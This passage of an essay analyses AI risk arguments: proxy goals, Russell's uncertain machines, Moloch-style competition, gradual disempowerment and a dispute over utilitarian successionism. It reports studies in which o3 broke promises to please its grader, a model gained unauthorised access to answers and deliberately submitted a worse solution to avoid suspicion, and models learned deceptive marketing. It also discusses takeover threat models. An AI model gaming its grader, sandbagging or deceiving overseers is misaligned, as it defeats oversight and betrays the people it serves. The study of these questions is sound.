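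The model leaves out the machine's feelings. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) writes that catastrophe requires only a very competent machine and people who cannot completely specify what they want, not an "emergent consciousness" with its own objectives. The machine could even be warm. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to comfort lonely people, and measures how comforted they say they are after each conversation. The chatbot might score best on this measure by becoming the only one they talk to. Its users would then lose their friends, even though it always sounded kind.

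The machine does not have to be utilitarian. The theorem applies to any proxy that rises with the features it counts, whether these are paperclips or promises kept. A utilitarian would object to most of the results, because a world of paperclip factories contains no wellbeing. Utilitarians who built a machine to maximise wellbeing would face the same problem, because they would have to tell it how to recognise wellbeing, and a measure such as smiles would leave most of it out.

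### Machines that stay uncertain

Human employers face a milder version of the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's goal to a contract, which can never cover every situation. Unlike a machine that pursues only its stated goal, a builder also uses common sense, and won't brick the neighbour's cat into a wall just because the contract doesn't mention it.

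Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could leave unchanged every feature missing from the proxy, or the human could update the proxy regularly as things change. In their model, combining the two leads to the best possible state. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. Neth also objects that the human would need to measure how much each feature currently matters, and people use proxies because they can't measure this. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse, then looking for a better proxy. This works only if people notice in time and the robot lets them stop it.

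Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed goals. Their only objective would be to satisfy human preferences, and they would start out uncertain about what those preferences are. They would learn them from what people do, including what they say, ask for and forbid.

The uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a household robot plans to clear out the attic. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner would love this, worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is

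0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it asks first, and she says no whenever she would hate the result, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by its owner's standards, which are the only ones it has, if it gives her the chance to refuse the plan. It would gain nothing by asking if it were certain she would love the plan, or if she misjudged her own wishes more than 40% of the time. So the safeguard weakens as the robot grows more confident, and it depends on people knowing roughly what they want.

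Russell lists other unsolved problems. People's actions are a poor guide to their preferences. A chess player who blunders, for example, does not want to lose. Preferences also change, and a machine might gradually mould people into wanting whatever is easiest to supply, as the rulers in *Brave New World* do deliberately.

### The charge that AI research assumes utilitarianism

Several critics think that Russell and his colleagues have brought in a moral theory without defending it. In *How to Be Good*, an essay for Slate, Elkus (2016) asked whose values a machine would learn, and whether it could learn about American race relations from *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?*, a mostly critical account of the essay, Elkus also wrote that Russell's talk of trade-offs and value functions assumes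 that a machine ought to be "an artificial utilitarian".

That charge is hasty, because a machine can have a value function without being utilitarian. Elkus made a stronger point about power when he said the harder problem was which humans get to make AI obey their values, and that "no amount of data-driven algorithms is going to solve it". Russell's proposal does not settle who will own the machines.

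John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made the charge more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He argues that Russell treats the right act as whatever best fulfils human preferences overall, which is preference utilitarianism, and that something like this is close to the default among leading figures in AI. His objection is partly the familiar one about aggregation. If enough bloodthirsty Romans want to watch lions eat a few Christians, their preferences could outweigh those of the Christians. He adds that many preferences come from prejudice, ignorance or getting used to oppression, and that ethics has to ask what people ought to want.

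Tasioulas proposes a "humanistic" ethics that recognises many values, including friendship, justice and mercy, without assuming that a formula can always pick the best option. How people reach decisions also matters in this ethics. He thinks patients should mostly want the most accurate cancer diagnosis, whether it comes from a person or a machine. But he thinks a defendant sentenced by a machine loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because a fellow citizen can answer for a judgment and might one day face one. He also thinks living well means taking part in worthwhile activities, so a government could not provide good lives by putting a happiness drug in the water. For the same reason, he doubts that a basic income would make up for the loss of work.

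The philosopher Ruth Chang, also at Oxford, goes further in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021). She argues that even complete knowledge of human values might not help, because AI designers treat values as quantities on one scale, like weights, and human values may not fit that model. Someone agonising between two careers may find that neither is better and that they are not equal either. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for one would settle the matter, but it usually does not. Chang calls such options "on a par". She also thinks people partly create their values by committing to one option, in which case a machine could not have found those values by watching them beforehand.

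These are good reasons to doubt that a single number can represent everything people value. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion from within computer science. But these reasons don't remove the danger of an incomplete goal. Neth's condition needs only some ranking of possible worlds, and the ranking can have gaps. A person may be unable to rank teaching against surgery and still be sure that both are better than a life without friends. If anything, Chang's view makes the danger greater, because it implies that no list of features could be complete.

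Russell answers some of this in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, a magazine article that quotes him at length. He says that "putting in values" is the mistake he wants to avoid, and that by "value" he means only how much someone wants something, "from pizza to paradise". He says a machine could learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and would not need to solve moral dilemmas, because the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma. He adds that even a simple utilitarian AI that summed everyone's utilities would respect different ways of life, since a choice that affected only one group would reflect that group's values.

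This approach deals well with the question of whose values to install, at least for choices that affect one person or group. It deals less well with Tasioulas's objection. Russell says that a person's right to life trumps someone else's religious wish to kill them "every time". Most people agree, but adding up preferences gives that answer only when the preferences against the killing outweigh those for it. Russell acknowledges that weighing one person's interests against another's remains an open problem.

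Russell can accommodate Chang's point about commitment more easily. An uncertain machine could leave the choice of career to the person, and he expects such machines to widen people's options even without any information about what those people prefer.

### Models that pursue their score

Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. A model might learn to do the task well, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

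*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that cares about what its developers want. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reverses the two. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about what its developers want should follow the leadership in both cases.

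They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was honest when it believed honesty would score well. Its written reasoning often stated the choice, and it could acknowledge the conflict and still side with the grader. On 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences in trivial matters, such as double quotation marks, as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers, with no grader involved, its behaviour changed comparatively little.

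In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied an open model that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The public did not use these versions of o3, and the trend was stronger on some tests than others. But newer models have shown similar signs. The paper cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

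The results support the first part of the argument, that a capable system can come to pursue what gets measured at the expense of what people meant. They also complicate Russell's account, in which people insert the bad goal themselves, because nobody at OpenAI told o3 to please its grader. The experiments do not show that such a system would push what was left out to an extreme, since breaking a promise in a coding task is far less serious than ending companionship.

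### What models learn from text

The paperclip story dates from a time when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Large language models instead learn from human writing, which covers boredom, friendship and nearly everything else that a programmer might forget to list. Almost any current chatbot can explain what would be wrong with replaying one experience forever. This is a serious objection to the original examples, because a machine that has learned from human writing is much less likely to overlook love by accident.

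It answers the argument as a whole less well, because a system can know what people value without acting on it. The late version of o3, for example, evidently understood what a promise was. Models' answers to moral dilemmas are also weak evidence, because they mainly show what a model has learned to write. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, as Elkus's example of the Klan film suggests, so something other than the text has to determine which parts a model acts on.

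At present the remedy is mostly further training, which relies on graders of its own. This training may teach a model to care about honesty or only that graders reward it, and the difference would appear when the model thought nobody was grading it. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more varied examples may not help, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will pass them all. Their o3 results come from before any safety training, so they do not show how much of the problem such training would remove.

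## Competition that rewards efficiency over human needs

Things people value could also disappear without any machine having the wrong goal. If companies and countries compete, and those that spend less on leisure, friendship and care grow faster, these goods could shrink year after year even though almost everyone wants them. Persuading people to reject this future would not prevent it, because nobody would have chosen it.

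### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) questioned the belief that evolution, whether biological or technological, keeps producing better forms of life. Both of his scenarios involve mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would copy a person's mind into a computer. Uploaded people could duplicate themselves almost instantly, so any trait that helped them earn a living would spread very fast.

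In one scenario, uploads begin to outsource their thinking. Someone who can rent an excellent arithmetic module has little reason to keep their own, and later they rent modules for language and for decisions about their personal life. Bostrom compared uploads who still do everything themselves to hobbyists who knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so they lose out over time. Eventually there may be only a network of modules, far more intelligent than anything today but with no conscious beings in it. Bostrom objected to a world with no one to enjoy it, not to minds made of silicon. He later described such a society as "a Disneyland with no children", an image that opens Raemon's *Takeoff & Takeover* (2022), a collection of essays on AI.

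In the other scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. People enjoy jokes, dancing and sport because these tastes suited their ancestors' circumstances, and Bostrom saw no guarantee that such tastes would remain an advantage.

Play and art might survive as ways of showing off, much as the peacock's tail does. A huge tail reliably signals fitness to peahens because only a fit peacock can support one. Bostrom doubted that showing off would preserve much. Uploads would not need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could check their abilities using fewer resources than a display would. Some forms of showing off, such as gang violence, are also not worth preserving.

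He also thought today's high incomes might be temporary. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and people now have fewer children than they could support. Uploads that copied themselves freely could push incomes down to subsistence.

Bostrom argued only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either would happen. A company can already copy an AI agent about as easily as Bostrom imagined copying a person, so the scenarios may be less remote than their reliance on uploading makes them seem.

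### Alexander's fish farms

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gave this kind of trap its popular name. He used "Moloch" for systems that everybody inside them may hate but nobody can change alone. He took the name, which belongs to an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so the waste from all 1,000 farms wipes out all the profit. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month.

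| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | n/a |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | n/a | $0 |

A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 from the extra pollution, while the other 999 farms lose $1 each. Every farmer does better by switching off, whatever the others do, so they all switch off and end up with nothing. A voluntary pact doesn't help much, because each farmer would most like everyone else to sign it while staying out himself.

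Alexander generalised this to any competition in which people have an opportunity to gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. In a passage quoted in AI Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, he wrote, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage and everybody is worse off. The same page gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another, even though the total funding they receive doesn't increase.

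The farmers are not utilitarians. A utilitarian farmer would run the filter even if nobody else did, because it costs $300 and saves the farms on the lake a total of $1,000. But if banks lent only to the most profitable farms, the utilitarian might be the first to go bankrupt.

*slaying alexanders moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes people are 100% selfish, and suggests that niceness might win if they were only 95% selfish. With these figures it wouldn't, because a farmer would have to care about a neighbour's dollar about 30% as much as their own before the filter was worth running. But neighbours can also shame or fine one another, and a fine of $300 would solve the problem. The political economist Elinor Ostrom shared a Nobel prize in 2009 for her work on how communities, including fishing villages, use rules of this kind to manage shared resources. These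 communities were mostly small and stable, and their members could see who was cheating. Rival AI companies or governments have more difficulty checking on one another.

### Hanson's hard-working emulations

The economist Robin Hanson imagined a society much like Bostrom's and found much to like in it. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a world run by "ems" (emulations), software copies of human brains. Most are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. They work for most of their waking hours at wages close to subsistence, and many exist only long enough to finish one task. Ordinary humans can't compete with them for work, and those who have investments live on them.

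Hanson expects ems to have friends, fall in love and take pride in their skill. They would live in pleasant virtual surroundings and never be hungry or ill. He points out that most people in history were poor and worked hard, and that many still thought their lives worth living.

In Hanson's scenario, a very efficient society need not be joyless, because employers would choose to copy people who like working. But Hanson assumes that nobody learns to take an emulated mind apart and rebuild it. If somebody did, employers could remove the ems' friendships and pride whenever they got in the way, leaving workers like Bostrom's outsourcers. The ems' contentment would also be open to suspicion, like that of the citizens in *Brave New World*, because in both cases somebody selected for it.

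### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One spends generously on leisure and care and grows by 5% a year. The other spends as little as possible on them and grows by 7%. After t years the faster group's share of the total is

1.07^t / (1.05^t + 1.07^t)

| Years | Slower group's wealth (start = 1) | Faster group's wealth (start = 1) | Faster group's share |
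|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 11 | 29 | 72% |
| 100 | 132 | 868 | 87% |
| 200 | 17,300 | 753,000 | 98% |

The slower group never gets poorer. After 200 years it is about 17,300 times as rich as at the start, but it holds only 2% of the total wealth. Bostrom distinguished this relative decline from dying out, but he thought it would still be a disaster, because the faster group would use up space, energy and materials that could have supported better lives. Relative decline is also dangerous for the slower group, because with only 2% of the money it will not get much when both groups bid for the same land.

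The model assumes that no government intervenes, that nobody changes sides, and that leisure and care only reduce growth. Changing any of these assumptions can reverse the result.

Suppose a government takes 1% of the faster group's wealth every year, after that year's growth, and gives it to the slower group. The slower group's share then settles at

(1.07 × 0.01) / (1.07 − 1.05) = 53.5%

and stays there. Even half that tax would preserve a share of about 27%. The sums come out the same with no tax at all if 1% of the faster group, measured by wealth, decide each year that they have enough and join the slower group, and nobody moves the other way.

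Bostrom favoured taxes and subsidies of this kind because he doubted that people who value leisure could protect it just by paying for it. Richer rivals might rob them or lobby for unfair laws, and their own descendants might want different things. And if a million people all hope that joy will exist in the distant future, each may spend their money on something else because their own contribution would make almost no difference.

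The tax slows the growth of the country that imposes it. At its settled share, the country grows by about 5.9% a year, while a rival made up entirely of the faster group grows by 7%. If the two start equal, the rival holds 73% of their combined wealth after a century. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control the process permanently. It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone upholds. But a singleton that went wrong would have no rivals to correct it, so it could be as dangerous as the competition it was meant to control.

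The assumption that leisure and care slow growth is often false today. Exhausted workers make mistakes, and people look for other jobs if they never see their children. If care added more to growth than it took away, the group that provided it would take over. But machines don't need sleep or childcare, so an economy that relied on them would have much less to gain from looking after people.

### Gradual disempowerment

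*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Voters and shoppers also steer these institutions on purpose, but the paper treats the dependence as more important, and says people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. The argument doesn't require an AI system to seize power or disobey anyone.

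Companies need workers, so they pay them, and the workers spend the money on things they want. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages stop being people's main source of income, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Strikes lose their force, and a harmful industry that decent people refuse to work for can use AI instead. A firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that lets AI make the decisions. Expectations can speed up automation, because few people will train for ten years for a job they expect a machine to take. Wages could rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay in the early years would not be reassuring.

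Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them, although it can do terrible harm. AI systems can now write songs and essays, recommend them, and keep people company. If they also become a large part of the audience, ideas could spread because they suit machines. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted its conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

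States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues agree with historians who think this need helped produce public schools and wider voting rights. Rulers also have to worry that troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that could tax AI companies, police its citizens with AI and draft its laws with AI would need its people much less. The closest existing examples are "rentier states", which live mainly on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

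Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state can't be relied on to restrain a harmful economy, because influence between the two can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their profits to sway politicians and public opinion. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. The incentives to adopt AI also operate everywhere at once, since companies want lower costs, governments want an advantage over other governments, and lonely people want company.

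In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide much. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more value people forgo under a limit, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

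### Objections and later work

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes the most developed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that all the feedback in the scenario makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He finds this implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies, and expects protest movements, countermovements, and countries that adopt AI at very different speeds. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. People anticipating the technology might therefore cause the most serious upheaval before it arrives.

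This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who asked whether people would notice and resist. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to change laws and opinions in their favour, and that AI surveillance could break up protests before they had any effect. But that answer applies best late in the process. Early on, workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, and Jedlička is right that this is when a backlash is most likely. He does not show that the backlash would succeed, or that the conflict would be less harmful than the decline it interrupted.

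Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a different doubt when the paper came out. If developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want, at little extra cost, people could have expert AI advisers that warned them where things were heading and helped them prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in the paper that this isn't enough, because society can drift even if every system follows its instructions. A factory owner's loyal adviser might correctly tell her that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her staff. Like Alexander's farmers, she already understands the problem. Good advisers would help most if they also made agreements easier to negotiate and enforce, which they might.

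It is also debatable how much being needed protects people. The Dutch state needed its citizens' taxes and votes throughout the benefits scandal and still ruined thousands of families. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved. On the other hand, rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Laws and voting rights can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners have working children, and Norway still relies on Norwegians to run the country, so neither case shows what would happen if hardly anyone's labour were needed.

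A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), tries to make the argument more concrete with a flowchart that runs from capable AI, through widespread use and lost jobs, to people who can't afford to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy has to come late in the chain, by making sure people's needs are met. That would prevent starvation, but the paper leaves out the objection that people would then depend on whoever pays them.

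Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* describes an October 2025 study in which Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, and the models were deceptive even when told to be truthful. The audiences were simulated, and real customers may punish a seller who lies to them. Still, the experiment reproduces Alexander's mechanism on a small scale, because the models sacrificed honesty to win.

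### What the fall in labour's share shows

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, an early sign should be that workers receive a smaller share of a country's income. In the United States, that share has fallen to a record low of 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

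The timing suggests that AI is not the main cause of the fall in US workers' share of income. Labour's share of nonfarm business income was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to a chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Most of the fall had happened before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that recent productivity gains also predate AI.

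Economists disagree about the other causes. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how business income is recorded. The last can lower labour's share without making any worker poorer. If the owner of a small company starts taking her income as profit instead of salary, labour's share falls even though she does the same work for the same money. Phillips emphasises bargaining power, which he says has become much worse in the last five years. AI could be contributing to that, since an employer can threaten to automate a job long before doing so is possible, but we can't distinguish this effect from that of weak unions or a slack job market by looking at the overall share.

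The long decline in the American series is also hard to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' description of labour's share as having stayed at around 60% for over a century. They also report that consumer spending has remained fairly stable. Households evidently kept buying things as wages shrank relative to the economy, partly with dividends, pensions and government benefits. So far, much of the money that used to go to workers has gone to shareholders. This is a serious inequality problem, but because shareholders are human, it isn't yet a loss of human control. Kulveit and colleagues propose better indicators, such as how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and how many major corporate decisions they make.

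### Whether institutions will set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who would leave things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology does. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it does very well, and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

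Much of a manager's or a judge's work is open-ended, so if they are right, people will keep many positions of influence for longer than the benchmarks suggest. Kulveit and colleagues could accept most of this, since their scenario is gradual by definition, but they would add that competition also acts on institutions. A hospital or ministry that takes ten years to adopt AI carefully may come under pressure from one that took two years.

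Slower change still makes a difference. If cautious institutions narrowed the gap between the two groups in the growth model from two percentage points to one, the faster group would need about 100 years instead of 50 to reach 72% of the total. That would leave more time to agree on something like the 1% tax, although the slower group could most easily win the vote at the beginning, while it still held half the wealth.

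## Replacing humans with happier machines: the dispute about utilitarians in AI companies

In the competition argument, humans lose out although almost nobody wants them to. But some people think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity, a view now known as successionism. In September 2026 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks accused people in AI companies who follow utilitarian moral theory of leaning towards this view. He argued that some of them might risk humanity to increase total wellbeing.

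### Nozick's utility monster

The argument starts from the "utility monster", a thought experiment by Robert Nozick, who also devised the experience machine. He imagined creatures that gain far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If a monster enjoys a sandwich a thousand times as much as a hungry child does, a utilitarian should give it the child's sandwich, then the next one, and so on until the child starves. Nozick thought this result was unacceptable.

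One reply is that no such creature exists, and that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human one. But as the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984, it is easy to imagine a population millions of times larger, and that could raise total well-being by just as much.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that AI could turn the utility monster thought experiment into a practical problem. They consider "monster" an insulting name for someone who could have an extraordinarily good life, so they use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that get far more wellbeing than a human does from the same resources.

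"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Some are mundane. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so a digital population could grow as much in years as a human one does in centuries. Digital minds would not need housing or fall ill. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. A mind on faster hardware might have thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

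Other routes depend on designing what the mind feels or wants. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made the worst human pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. An engineer would not have to copy that imbalance. If what matters is satisfying preferences, as preference utilitarians believe, a mind could be given wishes that are easy to grant, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist. The argument also applies for people who think friendship and knowledge are good in themselves, since a digital mind might keep more friends for longer and know more than a human.

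Shulman and Bostrom reason that with so many routes, at least one will probably work. But most of the routes assume that a machine can have experiences, so they could easily all fail together. The main exception is the route that relies on easily satisfied preferences, because a thing can arguably have preferences without feeling anything, though it is hard to care much about satisfying such a being's preferences.

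*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the list also mixes two different ideas. The first is a single AI that feels a thousand times as much joy as a person and so has a stronger claim than any person, which makes it a monster in Nozick's sense. The second is a billion AIs with ordinary feelings, which are not monsters in that sense because each has only an ordinary claim.

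### Dividing ten thousand units

Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources. Each is worth 1 unit of wellbeing if humans get it and 1,000 if AIs do. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources, which would work out like this:

| Division | Humans' wellbeing | AIs' wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Everything to AIs | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
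| 0.01% to humans, the rest to AIs | 1 | 9,999,000 | 9,999,001 |

Leaving humans one unit lowers the total by 999, or about 0.01%. That unit could still make people very rich. If digital minds expanded the economy to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's entire economy. Shulman and Bostrom think most people might find that share at least 90% as desirable as having everything.

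They therefore favour the compromise over either extreme. It would do very well by both standards, would hedge against one of the moral views being wrong, and might avoid a conflict. They say that from "a simple utilitarian perspective" humans ought to hand over all their resources and perish once they are no longer useful, but they are describing what the theory implies and do not recommend it.

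The compromise lowers total wellbeing only slightly, but humans have no right to it under the theory. A strict utilitarian still ranks the second row above the third. If guaranteeing the humans' share took guards and laws that used another 1% of the resources, the total would fall by a further 100,000 to protect wellbeing worth 1. Pope Leo's complaint about "necessary sacrifices" applies directly to that reasoning.

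The figures are harsher than they need to be, though, because they treat every unit as equally valuable to humans. The first unit might keep eight billion people alive, and the rest might only add luxuries. A utilitarian would spare humanity for its own sake if that first unit were worth more than 1,000. Nobody knows whether it would be, so humans would have good reason to want a firmer guarantee of survival.

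Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a government pays every citizen an equal basic income and then recognises digital minds as citizens. If they copy themselves fast enough, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to live, and they would outvote humans in every election. Shulman and Bostrom respond by imagining that humans could reproduce as easily. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, countries would surely limit births, and someone who cloned himself before an election might have to share one vote with his clones. Since we would accept such limits for humans, similar limits on AIs would not necessarily be prejudiced.

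The harder task is to make the arrangement last once humans are a tiny minority and slow compared with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. Programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and there is no obvious neutral choice, although choosing these preferences may look like manufacturing the mind's consent.

### The argument of "Suicidal Compassion"

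Hendrycks made his accusation in *Suicidal Compassion*, which AI Frontiers published as guest commentary. He directs the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that launched AI Frontiers in 2025. He has also worked with xAI, which competes with Anthropic, the company he criticises most. TIME reported that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest.

His argument has these steps:

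1. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing and give no preference to any species.
2. AIs may come to feel pleasure and pain, and their wellbeing would then count.
3. AIs could get more wellbeing out of each watt than humans do, and there could be far more of them.
4. So where humans and AIs compete for resources, the theory favours the AIs, even if humans die out.
5. Many influential people in AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way.
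6. Nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee humans a small share, so these people may have to choose between human survival and a chance of vastly more wellbeing.
7. Some of them would choose the wellbeing.

Hendrycks concludes that utilitarian influence in AI companies is an "insider threat" and that the government should block it once AI systems can do more of the research themselves.

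The first four steps are mostly sound as an account of the theory. To support the second step, Hendrycks cites early evidence that models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, though he concedes that this proves nothing. The fourth step follows if the third is true by a large enough margin, as it is in the table.

The fifth step needs evidence about actual people, and there is little of it. Hendrycks points to senior staff with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the available time and money. He says Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians, and that effective altruists also hold leading alignment positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 70% of respondents said utilitarianism was the moral view closest to their own. But the survey had no question about whether AIs should replace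 humans, and someone can join the movement because malaria nets are a cheap way to save children.

Hendrycks also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AI will be "morally superior to humans". Critch's estimate doesn't come from a survey, and it isn't specifically about utilitarians, since a person might consider AIs morally superior because they would keep their promises. It is also much lower than the "large fraction" of AI developers whom Hendrycks describes as utilitarian or close to it. Hendrycks cites no survey of AI staff or of the public, whose views he says the companies ignore.

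In the sixth step, Hendrycks imagines that voters decide to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge of society. Some utilitarians would call this "lock-in", meaning that one generation makes its values permanent, and they might be tempted to release an AI that could take over.

Hendrycks has found people who at least share the premise. The philosophy writer Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, wants humanity to hand most high-stakes decisions to "philosophically reflective AIs" that change their values in response to moral arguments. In an interview with Forethought, a research group where he was a visiting scholar, he described locking in current human values as a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. But the interview also covered electing AIs to office and whether humans could take back control, and arguing publicly for a handover is very different from sabotaging a vote. Hendrycks's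 other example, Forethought's Tom Davidson, wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but he was comparing AI with a single human dictator, as Hendrycks acknowledges.

Hendrycks admits that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse extinction, so the seventh step is a guess about how they would act in a situation that has not come up. Their actions so far fit that guess badly. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to adopt a single moral framework, and researchers who gave models trolley problems found that they are not consistently utilitarian. This doesn't show what a worried employee would do in an emergency, but it suggests that utilitarians at the company have not been trying to build their theory into its products.

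The proposed ban on utilitarians would punish people for a moral opinion, and anyone willing to release a dangerous AI would also be willing to lie about their opinions. Rules about conduct would be more effective. If no employee can release a model alone, it matters much less whether someone wants to release one because of utilitarian beliefs or a bribe.

Hendrycks makes a stronger argument when he says that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future, which is true whatever the group believes.

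### Accelerationists

Utilitarians aren't the only successionists. Accelerationists want as much intelligence, complexity and energy use as possible, and they see more capable AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. Critch guesses that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AIs will be fitter to survive.

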